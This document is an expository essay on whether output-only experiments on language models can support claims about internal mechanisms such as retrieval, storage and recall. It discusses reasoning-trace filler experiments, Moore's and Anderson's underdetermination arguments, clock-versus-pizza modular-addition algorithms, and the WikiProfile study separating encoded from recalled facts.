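# Claims about internal mechanisms in language-model papers that measure only outputs

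## Mechanism claims and output-only evidence

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that govern how it responds. When someone enters a prompt, the program uses the prompt and the weights to compute more numbers, called activations, which it uses to produce the next piece of text. Some researchers measure or alter the weights and activations directly, but most evaluation relies on output-only evidence, which is anything one can measure from what the model emits, such as its text, whether the text is correct, how answers vary over repeated tries, and the probabilities of particular words. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the default way of assessing deep learning systems in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals.

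Researchers who work only with a model's outputs often describe what happens inside it. They write that a model "retrieves" or "recalls" a fact, that it "stores" the fact, or that it has "memorised" an answer. These are mechanism claims, which describe the internal process that produces an output and not just the pattern in the outputs. Some are well supported and others go well beyond the data, but readers can rarely tell which from the verb alone.

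### One finding in four wordings

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model whose reasoning can be switched on or off, what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. With reasoning off, the model immediately gave the wrong answer, 2019. With reasoning on, it first wrote a reasoning trace, which is working text that precedes the final answer, and then correctly answered 2018. The trace contained nothing obviously useful, only a restatement of the question and a plan to run a search, though the model had no search tool in either case.

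A researcher can word this result in at least four ways, each of which asserts more than the last.

| Wording | What it adds | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern: "The model gives the right year more often with a trace than without." | A rate over repeated runs | Further runs in which both settings do equally well |
| Capacity: "The model can give the right year only if it writes a trace." | Prompts and runs that nobody has tried | One phrasing that reliably draws out 2018 with reasoning off |
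| Algorithm: "The model uses the trace as room for extra steps of computation, and these steps find the year." | A procedure | A meaningless trace of the same length that brings no benefit |
| Located causal process: "These components, working at these positions in the trace, bring the year from the weights to the answer." | Places in the network and their causal role | Disabling those components and getting 2018 as often as before |

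Even establishing the pattern takes more than one run with reasoning on and one with it off, because the model picks its words partly at random. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, and scored them with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k was higher with reasoning on for all three models they tested, on both datasets.

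The problem with the capacity wording is the word "only". As Barez and colleagues point out, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. A model that fails a hundred times with reasoning off might still succeed on the next try or, more importantly, with a different phrasing. Gekhman and colleagues call some answers "effectively unreachable" without reasoning, and "effectively" has to be read as allowing for that possibility. Success can also mislead, because a model that guesses among plausible years will probably hit 2018 at least once in a hundred tries. For one of the two datasets, the team chose types of question with many possible answers, which makes lucky hits rarer.

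They tested the algorithm wording by replacing the trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to fill the same length. The model still answered 2018, but it gave a wrong answer when the sentence appeared only once. If the long filler had failed, that would have been evidence against the idea that the model uses the trace as working room, at least for this question. An output-only experiment can therefore test an algorithm claim. This one supports only the limited conclusion that the length of the filler matters and the filler need not mean anything. The extra length may let the model search for the year or check a guess, or it may merely tip a close choice between 2018 and 2019, and the answers are consistent with all three.

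The experiments change the text that the model receives and grade the text it returns, so they provide no evidence about a located causal process. Yet the team writes of "key driving mechanisms" and "latent computation", and a reader who knows the field may well read these phrases as the strongest of the four wordings. Such vocabulary is common. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) compare four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and describe models as generating traces "to access their own memory".

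### From prompt to answer

Claims about a language model's internal mechanisms are about the steps that turn a prompt into an output, which Chang and Bergen (2023) describe in *Language Model Behavior*. The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words; "This is preposterous!" might become six tokens. It then turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100 in the models Chang and Bergen survey. In each layer, units called attention heads mix information between token positions, and a second network transforms the numbers at each position separately. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

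At the end of the pass the model has a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The program then samples a token, adds it to the text and runs again. Suppose each year is a single token, 2019 has a logit of 2.0, 2018 has a logit of 1.5, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At T = 1 the model gives 2019 about 62 per cent of the time and 2018 about 38 per cent. A model can give a single wrong answer even when it is close to giving the right one, and a shift of slightly more than 0.5 in one logit would make 2018 the more likely answer.

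Every token of a reasoning trace becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so filler could in principle help by giving the model more positions at which to compute activations before it produces its answer.

Outputs can also show that a model is using parametric knowledge, which is information available to it because training left it in the weights, as opposed to text in the prompt. Suppose the prompt does not contain the year of Pennington's induction and the model has no search tool. If the model still names the right year more often than guessing would allow, the information must come from its weights. This result leaves open whether the weights hold something like a record of the induction or a set of loosely related facts that make 2018 a likely answer.

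### Three things called retrieval

The verb "retrieve" causes much confusion. In software that connects a language model to a search tool, retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt. Anyone can check whether this has happened by looking at the search tool's log. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), devotes a chapter to this kind of retrieval.

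Researchers also use "retrieval" for a model's copying from its prompt. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) attributes this copying to a small set of attention heads that carry information from the input to the output, and also calls the process "recall". Gekhman and colleagues instead use "retrieval" to mean producing a fact from the weights, with no document and nothing in the prompt to copy.

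Copying from the prompt and recalling a fact from the weights depend at least partly on different components. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) found that disabling the heads it identified severely damaged retrieval from the prompt, while accuracy on tasks such as naming the country that Paris belongs to stayed near its starting level. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) altered activations at chosen layers and could shift models from copying towards recall or the reverse, though copying was easier to induce. A paper that reports "improved retrieval" without saying which process it means therefore omits important information.

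Reasoning traces make it even harder to tell whether an answer came from the model's weights or its context. Once a model has written a fact from its weights into its trace, the final answer may simply copy it from there. When Gekhman and colleagues tested whether related facts in a trace help the model reach the answer, they therefore first removed the statements that revealed the answer.

### Levels of analysis and the word "mechanistic"

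The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply them to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr used a cash register as an example. Arithmetic explains why the order of the items doesn't change the total, but not whether the machine adds in decimal or binary, or whether it uses gears or chips.

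Of the four wordings, the one about an algorithm belongs to Marr's middle level, and the one about a located causal process belongs to his implementation level. Outputs can be evidence about an algorithm. Cognitive psychologists have for decades inferred mental processes from reaction times and patterns of error. Ku and colleagues give an example from GPT-4, an older model. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in ordinary text. A procedure that steps through the list and adds one for each letter should not do so much worse on 29. The scores are therefore strong evidence that the model doesn't use this algorithm, or at least doesn't execute it faithfully, but they don't show which algorithm it does use.

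Inferring an algorithm from behaviour still requires a separate argument. In a debate about what language models can teach us about human language, Resnik and other commentators used Marr's levels of analysis to argue that a match between models and people at the computational level does not by itself justify conclusions about the levels below. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to them, accepts that researchers must state which level they are aiming at and what evidence would bear on it.

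Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". Some researchers apply it to any study of a model's internals, some to any work from a particular research community, and some to the whole field of AI interpretability. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research discovers causal mechanisms, at the level of intermediate representations, that explain how a network gets from input to output. The standard example is the induction head. Given "ABABA", a model can predict "B" because some attention heads locate an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe exclude from this sense both behavioural tests with input-output pairs and work that examines the internals but only correlates activations with inputs or outputs. Barez and colleagues also require mechanistic research to engage with the internals and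 to make causal claims backed by intervention.

The filler experiment shows why both conditions matter. It is causal because the team changed the trace, held the question fixed and observed a different answer. It is not mechanistic in the narrow sense, because the team examined nothing between the input text and the output text, but that is not a defect. "Mechanism" also has a looser everyday sense, in which any factor that drives an effect may count as one, and a paper can use the word that way without error. The problem arises when readers cannot tell which sense is meant. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a behavioural study of the model Gemma 4, avoids this problem by listing what its results do not show. It states that the study characterises only input-output relationships and makes no claims about internal representations.

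### Words defined by a test

Another way to keep a claim within its evidence is to give the contested word an operational definition, which defines it by the test that measures it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study of stored and recalled facts, does this for "encodes". Under its definition, a model encodes a fact if more than half of its gradable answers correctly reproduce the fact in a context like the one in which it probably appeared in training. This definition makes the basis of the claim explicit, and other researchers can repeat the test, including on commercial models whose weights are not public.

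Calderon and colleagues define encoding purely by observable behaviour, so "encodes" means only "passes this test". In ordinary usage, the word means that the fact sits somewhere in the weights, which would explain why the model passes. The two meanings are hard to keep apart over the length of a paper. Calderon and colleagues also describe the test as showing whether facts are "stored in the model's parameters", and later conclude that the model "already stores the answer". At one point they allow that a fact may be encoded but missed by their tasks. This is impossible under their own definition, so the sentence makes sense only if "encoded" has its ordinary meaning.

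Summary scores can also be mistaken for evidence about a model's internals. Gekhman and colleagues measure the benefit of reasoning as the average relative gain in pass@k, with more weight on large k. Less capable models such as Qwen3-32B scored high, which the team takes to imply that they have more "hidden knowledge". But relative gain depends on a model's starting pass@k. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent is a gain of 100 per cent, while a rise from 50 to 60 per cent is a gain of only 20 per cent. A less capable model can therefore score higher without having more hidden knowledge.

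### Why the difference matters in practice

The wording matters mainly because it can change what a reader does. Someone who only wants the right year from Gemini-2.5-Flash can turn reasoning on, and for that purpose the pattern is enough. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know whether the fact is in the weights. If it isn't, the problem is storage, and Calderon and colleagues recommend changes to the initial training, such as a larger model or wider data coverage. If the fact is there but the model fails to produce it when asked, the problem is access. For that, they point to later stages of training, which often improve how a model uses what it already has, and to reasoning when the question is asked. A developer who gets the diagnosis wrong could pay for a larger model to supply facts the old one already had, or try to elicit facts that were never there.

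A developer who has to delete dangerous knowledge from a model and leave everything else intact may need to locate the parts of the network that hold it, and Barez and colleagues note that behavioural evaluation doesn't help with this. A run of wrong answers also can't show that the deletion worked, because the model may still hold the knowledge. With reasoning off, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the wrong year for Pennington, but it gave the right one after a page of "Let me think."

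## Why the same outputs can come from different mechanisms

When Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the right year after a page of filler, at least three explanations fitted the result. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. More evidence of the same kind often resolves it, but an argument from the theory of computing and another from cognitive psychology show that some differences between mechanisms never appear in outputs, however many a researcher collects.

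### Moore's sealed machines

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter with a machine in a sealed box. The machine has a finite number of states, each with a fixed output. The present state and the input together determine the next state. The experimenter can feed in any sequence of inputs and record the outputs, but can't open the box.

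Suppose a box has one button and one lamp, and each press switches the lamp on or off. The simplest machine that does this has two states. Another cycles through four states, with the lamp on in the second and fourth. Their mechanisms differ because one counts presses in twos and the other in fours, but any sequence of presses produces the same lamp behavior in both.

Moore called two states indistinguishable if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. If every state of each machine is indistinguishable from some state of the other, any record an experimenter gets from one machine could equally have come from the other. Experiments can therefore identify at most a class of machines that behave alike, or the smallest machine in that class, which merges each set of indistinguishable states into one.

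This holds even with unlimited experiments, and real experiments are finite. A third machine could behave like the first two for a thousand presses and then leave the lamp on for good. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in some other one. But if the experimenter knows how many states two candidate machines have, and can start each from a known state, any difference in behaviour will show up in some input sequence no longer than their combined number of states. For language models, such bounds are far too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens.

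Moore also proved that a single experiment cannot always reveal which state a machine started in, even if every pair of its states can be told apart by some experiment. In his four-state example, any first input sends two different states to the same state, so later outputs cannot show which of the two the machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a later discussion of the theorem, compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. This matters less for language models, because a researcher can restart one with the same prompt as often as necessary.

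### Anderson on representation and process

Moore's argument is about whole machines, and the psychologist John Anderson made a similar one about the form in which a mind holds information. In *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), he argued that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute over whether people hold mental images as something like pictures or something like sentences. His reason was that a theory of representation predicts nothing until one adds a theory of the processes that use the representation.

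Suppose a theory holds that a person encodes a stimulus s as E(s), that a process P works on this code, and that a final step D turns the result into a response. The response is D(P(E(s))). Now take any rule f that translates each code into a different code in some other format, without ever giving two codes the same translation, so that a reverse rule f⁻¹ can translate back. One can then build a rival theory:

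- It encodes the stimulus as f(E(s)).
- Its process translates this back with f⁻¹, applies P, and translates the result with f.
- Its final step translates back with f⁻¹ and applies D.

Each translation cancels the one before it, so the response is again D(P(E(s))). The two theories use different representations but predict the same behaviour for every stimulus.

For example, one network might store the year 2018 as 2018, while another stores it as 82, the number of years before 2100. Both will give the same answers about which of two years came later if the first network picks the larger number and the second picks the smaller. A researcher who knew that a network always picks the larger number could work out its format from its answers, because a network that stored the number of years before 2100 would then get every pair wrong. Without that knowledge, correct answers are consistent with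 both formats.

The argument holds only if the translation loses no information and the rival process can take any form. The second condition is easier to challenge, because translating back and forth takes work, and some rival processes would be so clumsy that no brain or network is likely to contain them. Anderson allowed that parsimony, efficiency or physiological data might favour one theory over another. In a neural network, however, the translation can happen without extra work. If one layer multiplies its input by a matrix and passes the result straight to another layer that does the same, a programmer can change the first layer's weights so that it produces numbers in a different format, then change the second layer's weights to reverse the difference. The network's outputs stay exactly the same.

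Anderson's argument applies directly to whether a wrong answer reflects a problem of storage or of access. Storage concerns representation and access concerns process, so to infer one from behaviour, a researcher has to assume something about the other.

### The clock and the pizza

Rival mechanisms also arise in practice. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary training produces different algorithms for the same task. They trained small transformers, which have the same basic design as large language models, to do modular addition. This is the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 8 + 6 = 2.

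In both algorithms, the network represents each number as a point on a circle. On a clock face, the angle between neighbouring numbers is k = 2π/12, or 30 degrees, and the number a sits at (cos ka, sin ka).

The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplying parts of the two inputs together, since cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb). The "pizza" algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on a clock face. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. To double the angle, the network needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to compute with the simple units that make up most of a network.

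The two algorithms give each candidate answer c a different logit:

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance between the midpoint and the centre of the circle. It shrinks as the two numbers move apart. The following sums all equal 2:

| Sum | Clock: logit of 2 | Pizza: logit of 2 | Pizza: logit of the nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3 |
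|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms get the first three sums right, so a researcher can tell them apart by their logits but not by their accuracy. The clock algorithm's logit for the right answer stays at 1, while the pizza algorithm's falls. The pizza algorithm fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer gets a logit of 0.

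Networks compensate by using several circles, each with its own frequency k. Each frequency arranges the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues used addition modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite but some come close enough to cause errors. When they cut one pizza network down to a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles and 100 per cent with six.

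To tell the algorithms apart, "The Clock and the Pizza" compares a network whose attention was fixed to weight all positions equally with one that had ordinary attention. One test used only logits. It divided the spread of the correct answer's logit among input pairs the same distance apart by the spread over all pairs. A low ratio means that distance explains most of the variation, as it should if the network uses the pizza algorithm. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

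Their other tests required access to the networks' internals. They measured how a logit changed when they slightly moved the point for a or the point for b. A pizza averages the two points, so both moves should have the same effect, whereas in a clock the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The two effects were 99 per cent similar with fixed attention and 33 per cent similar with ordinary attention. In another test, they altered the networks so that only one circle remained. The network with fixed attention then failed completely on pairs at certain distances, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on distance. In the altered fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

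These tests agree, and the logit test shows that outputs alone can sometimes distinguish two equally accurate algorithms. It worked because the team already had formulas for both. Many of their other networks fitted neither. Only about 34 per cent of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, so a researcher who assumed that every network was a clock or a pizza would have misdescribed most of them. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and the team left most of those algorithms unexplained.

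Logits can suggest the wrong mechanism even when a network uses the pizza algorithm. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) fitted both formulas to the logits of another network with fixed attention. The clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation and the pizza formula only 86 per cent, so anyone who saw only the logits would probably have concluded that the network used the clock algorithm. When the team separated out the part of the network's computation that uses absolute values, the pizza formula fitted better, at 99 per cent compared with 85 per cent for the clock formula.

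The difference came from a weaker signal at twice each neuron's main frequency. This signal raises the right answer's logit when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle and lowers it when they coincide, which evens out the variation that identifies the pizza algorithm. The logits were accurate, but the candidate mechanisms did not include the right one, a pizza algorithm with a built-in correction.

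### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after an old result about combining remainders. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the numbers that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

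According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks combine clues in a similar way. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie near one another on one of the circles. This is a vaguer clue than a remainder, because the neuron responds more strongly to some answers in the group than to others. Still, several circles together can identify the right answer. The team calculates that the number of circles needed should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. In the clocks, pizzas and simpler networks they trained, the number of circles followed this pattern closely.

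The argument depends on treating each neuron as a simple wave with one frequency. This worked well for the first layer, but later transformer layers often needed a more complicated formula. Narrow networks also had weaker secondary frequencies, which faded as the networks became wider. The evidence for a shared strategy is good within modular addition. The team suggests that the strategy extends to a much larger family of mathematical tasks, but did not test most of them.

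Even if McCracken and colleagues are right, a clock still multiplies and a pizza still averages. They compare the situation to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, which gives different code for the same procedure. Whether the clock and the pizza count as one mechanism or two therefore depends on the level of description, and the useful level depends on the question. The shared algorithm explains why both kinds of network learn several frequencies, but explaining why a network with one circle fails at 10 + 4 requires knowing that it averages. Researchers with full access to a network's internals still have to choose a level, and they can also find several explanations that fit equally well.

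### When outputs do constrain internals

Outputs can still be evidence about mechanisms. Moore's theorem applies only to machines that give the same outputs for every input. If two hypotheses predict different outputs for some input, a researcher can try that input and rule one of them out. This is why GPT-4's errors in counting letters were informative.

Finding inputs on which different mechanisms produce different outputs takes deliberate effort. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) discuss studies that treat AI models as models of human thinking because the two get similar scores. They point out that a model can match people well on average and still fail on the few comparisons the original experiment was designed to make. They recommend using tests for which rival theories predict different results, and running them on several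 models that differ in known ways.

Researchers could test two explanations of the filler experiment by comparing token probabilities before and after the filler, which is still output-only evidence. If filler merely tips close choices, it should help mainly when the right answer was already a near miss, and it should sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. If it gives the model room to search, it should also help when the right answer started with a very low probability. A clear result would favour one explanation over the other, but it could not rule out a third that nobody had thought of.

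Outputs can support a stronger inference about mechanism when a theorem links them to the network's design. Suppose a network adds two numbers modulo 12 by placing them on a single circle, like hours on a clock, and passing only their midpoint to its later layers. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3. The later layers receive the same input in both cases and must produce the same logits, although the right answers are 2 and 0. A network that reliably gets both sums right therefore doesn't work this way, whatever its later layers compute.

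Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) applied a theorem of this kind to commercial language models in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In the last step of a typical model, the program multiplies a list of d activations, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

Every list of logits z is therefore a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so the lists can't span more than d dimensions, however large the vocabulary. For example, in a toy model with three tokens and d = 2, the third logit might always equal the sum of the other two. A researcher can collect many lists of logits and calculate how many dimensions they span. If they span 4,000, the final layer must be at least 4,000 numbers wide. Finlayson and colleagues used this method to estimate the width of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, at about 4,096 without seeing its weights.

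This is a discovery about a model's internals made from its outputs alone. It doesn't contradict Moore, because he allowed the box to contain any machine, while this theorem assumes that the last step is a single matrix multiplication. The theorem also doesn't show what any of the 4,096 numbers represents. Papers that say a model "retrieves" a fact rarely have such a theorem to support them, so they have to rely on ruling out other mechanisms that could produce the same outputs.

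### The defence of behavioural research

Some researchers think the field undervalues behavioural evidence. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that careful experiments with prompts are a behavioural science, and distinguish them from trial-and-error searches for a prompt that works. They note that researchers found several of the best-known properties of language models, including the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, by changing inputs and observing outputs. Models are also in some ways easier to study than people, because a researcher can repeat an experiment with one detail changed and the model will not remember the first attempt.

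Holtzman and Tan also object to the idea that a rigorous statement about a model must be about its weights. They write that output probabilities are "as much an objective part of their mechanistic description as anything else". This is true in the sense that any correct account of the mechanism has to produce those probabilities, but many incorrect accounts produce them too, which is Moore's point. Holtzman and Tan accept that mechanistic research is better at identifying small differences in processing, and give the clock and the pizza as their example. They think the two approaches work best together, using prompts to find behaviour worth explaining and internal studies to explain it.

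*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) proposes studying language models with the methods of experimental psychology. Several of the reasons it gives are practical. Users see a model's behaviour, not its activations, that behaviour is often too complex to predict from what researchers know about the weights, and many companies keep the weights secret. Behavioural methods also work as easily on large models as on small ones. These are good reasons to study behaviour, but they don't bear on whether behaviour can identify a mechanism.

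Hagendorff and colleagues recommend starting an experiment with a hypothesis about an internal property, then working out how systems with and without that property would behave. The experiment also needs controls to rule out other causes of the expected behaviour. For example, a model that solves a well-known puzzle from a psychology paper may have seen the puzzle in training. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore recommend writing many versions of each task, with new wording, characters and order of events. If the model still succeeds, it is unlikely to be relying on memory of the original text.

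Controls like these answer part of the formal argument. Anderson showed that one can always construct another rival, but researchers have little reason to take seriously a rival built only to copy an existing theory. Scientists in every field ignore such explanations. The harder cases are those in which training produces several mechanisms, as it did with modular addition. There, a control rules out only the alternatives someone has thought of, and readers of the earlier work would not have expected Yip and colleagues' corrected version of the pizza algorithm.

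Hagendorff and colleagues also borrow psychology's distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. A person who gets an easy sum wrong may still know how to add. The distinction is sensible, but it makes Anderson's problem worse, because competence corresponds to the representation and the conditions that affect performance correspond to the process. If a researcher counts every success as evidence of competence and blames every failure on the conditions, no result can count against the hypothesis, so the researcher has to say beforehand which failures would.

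Their last argument is that psychological terms can help explain a model's behaviour even if nothing in the network corresponds to them directly. People explain one another's behaviour with beliefs and intentions without knowing which neurons are involved. On this view, "the model knows the year" is a useful summary because it lets us predict the model's answers to many differently worded questions. That is a reasonable use of "knows", and the formal case does not count against it. But the summary does not identify a component, so it is of little help to a developer who wants to delete the fact.

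Ku and colleagues make the most ambitious case, since they hope to learn about representations and processes from behaviour. In one of their examples, models that accept images easily find an object with a distinctive feature, but when the target differs only in its combination of features, they do worse as the number of objects grows. They also attribute one object's features to another. Psychologists predict this pattern for a system that processes many objects at once and uses the same features to represent all of them. The inference that the models work this way is fairly strong, because the hypothesis predicts particular errors that a system dealing reliably with one object at a time should not make.

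When researchers asked GPT-3 how similar pairs of musical notes were, its ratings fell as the notes moved apart but rose again at the octave. A statistical method that places similar items close together arranged the notes in a helix, as it does with human ratings. The helix accurately describes the ratings, but it is less certain that GPT-3 represents the notes this way. A model that represented them in a straight line would give the same ratings if it compared notes in a way that raised the rating for octaves. Ku and colleagues treat the ratings as a constraint on the representation, and they accept that causal claims need more evidence. They write that even finding a pattern directly in a model's activations can't establish that the pattern contributes to the behaviour until someone changes it and observes the effect.

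## Scored answers: claims that facts are stored but not recalled

Researchers usually take a correct answer as evidence that a language model has learned a fact, but a wrong answer could mean either that the model didn't store the fact or that it couldn't recall it. Researchers have tried to separate these cases by asking about the same fact in several ways and comparing the scores. Calderon and colleagues use this method in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to argue that the strongest models have stored almost all the facts in the test, and that most of the remaining errors are failures of recall.

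### Language models as knowledge bases

The argument about stored facts goes back to BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave two versions of BERT and four other models a cloze test, made up of sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". They recorded how highly each model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates, and defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap correctly. On general questions, the larger BERT had the right word among its top ten choices 57.1 per cent of the time. A knowledge base that relied on a system trained to extract facts from text scored 63.5 per cent.

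Petroni and colleagues presented this as an ability to "recall factual knowledge". They noticed that some wordings produced more correct answers than others, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what the models knew.

A lower bound holds only if right answers reflect knowledge, and critics soon found that some might not. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research, reports that BERT's accuracy fell sharply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negating words to the sentences, and that BERT could guess some answers from superficial cues. A person's name, for instance, may suggest where they were born. Critics also made a harder version of the test by removing the easy items, and *CoLAKE* (2020) calls the remaining items more "factual". On the original test's facts from Wikidata, a public database,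 *CoLAKE* reports that BERT ranked the right word first 32.5 per cent of the time. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, scored only 24.7 per cent, which is hard to explain by the number of facts in each model's training text.

Other researchers looked for ways to raise the scores. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that BERT did better with a more varied set of prompts and when questions came with relevant passages. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) combined a language model with a standard search system for the same purpose. But a relevant passage can contain the answer, and a copied answer is little evidence of what the model's weights store. With only one test per fact, researchers could not tell whether poor wording had made a score too low or guessing and copying had made it too high.

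### How WikiProfile tests a fact

Calderon and colleagues test each fact with and without the text in which it probably appeared during a model's training. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One comes from the page on Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of another band, Friends Again, and the bassist Bobby Paterson.

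Two tasks test whether a model encodes this fact. In the first, the model receives the page's text up to just before Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the second, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence. The team added the second task because models trained to answer questions may continue a text sensibly without stating the fact.

Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact without the source text. Two ask for the bassist, one in words close to the page's and one in a conversational style. The other two name the bassist and ask for the band. WikiProfile also has multiple-choice questions, but the definitions of encoding and knowledge don't use them.

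Each model gave eight responses to every item, and Gemini-2.5-Pro, acting as the grader, compared them with the right answer. The grade for an item is

g = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. Evasive responses and those at the wrong level of detail don't count. The model passes an item if g is above 0.5, which takes five correct responses if all eight count.

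A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of the two source-text tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. Calderon and colleagues deliberately made the second rule stricter. They reason that one success with the source text is enough to show that the fact is stored, but that knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone words a question or which way round they ask it.

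### What the models scored

The team tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and collected about 4.5 million responses. They ran the four knowledge questions with and without "thinking", their word for a reasoning trace. They tested encoding only without thinking, since a trace might help a model work out a fact it had not stored. Each fact then falls into one of five groups, and the table gives the percentage of facts in each group for four of the models.

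| Model | Not encoded, not known | Encoded, not known even with thinking | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Not encoded, known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro 98 per cent. Without thinking, GPT-5 encoded but failed to recall 34 per cent of all the facts, and Gemini-3-Pro 26 per cent. The smallest Gemma3 model neither encoded nor knew 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the largest, but the share encoded but not recallable even with thinking rose from 13 to 32 per cent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but are not necessarily better at producing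 them.

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most-visited 20 per cent of pages with facts from the least-visited 20 per cent. GPT-5 encoded 98.4 per cent of the popular facts and 90.7 per cent of the rare ones, a gap of under 8 points. Without thinking, it recalled 77.8 per cent of the popular facts it had encoded and 52.9 per cent of the rare ones, a gap of about 25 points. Calderon's team thinks that the strongest models have stored most of the rare facts but have trouble recalling them. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed errors about rare facts on limited capacity.

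Thinking helped most with facts that the models had encoded. In models trained to write reasoning traces, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they could not otherwise recall, but less than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded.

Bad questions or unreliable grading probably don't explain these results. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the first on 98.2 per cent of 4,160 sampled responses. The team reviewed 237 facts for which four strong models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them. They then checked 50 facts on which three of the four models had failed and found three errors. Errors at that rate are too few to account for a quarter to a third of all facts, though they matter more for the 11 or 12 per cent that the models still fail to recall with thinking.

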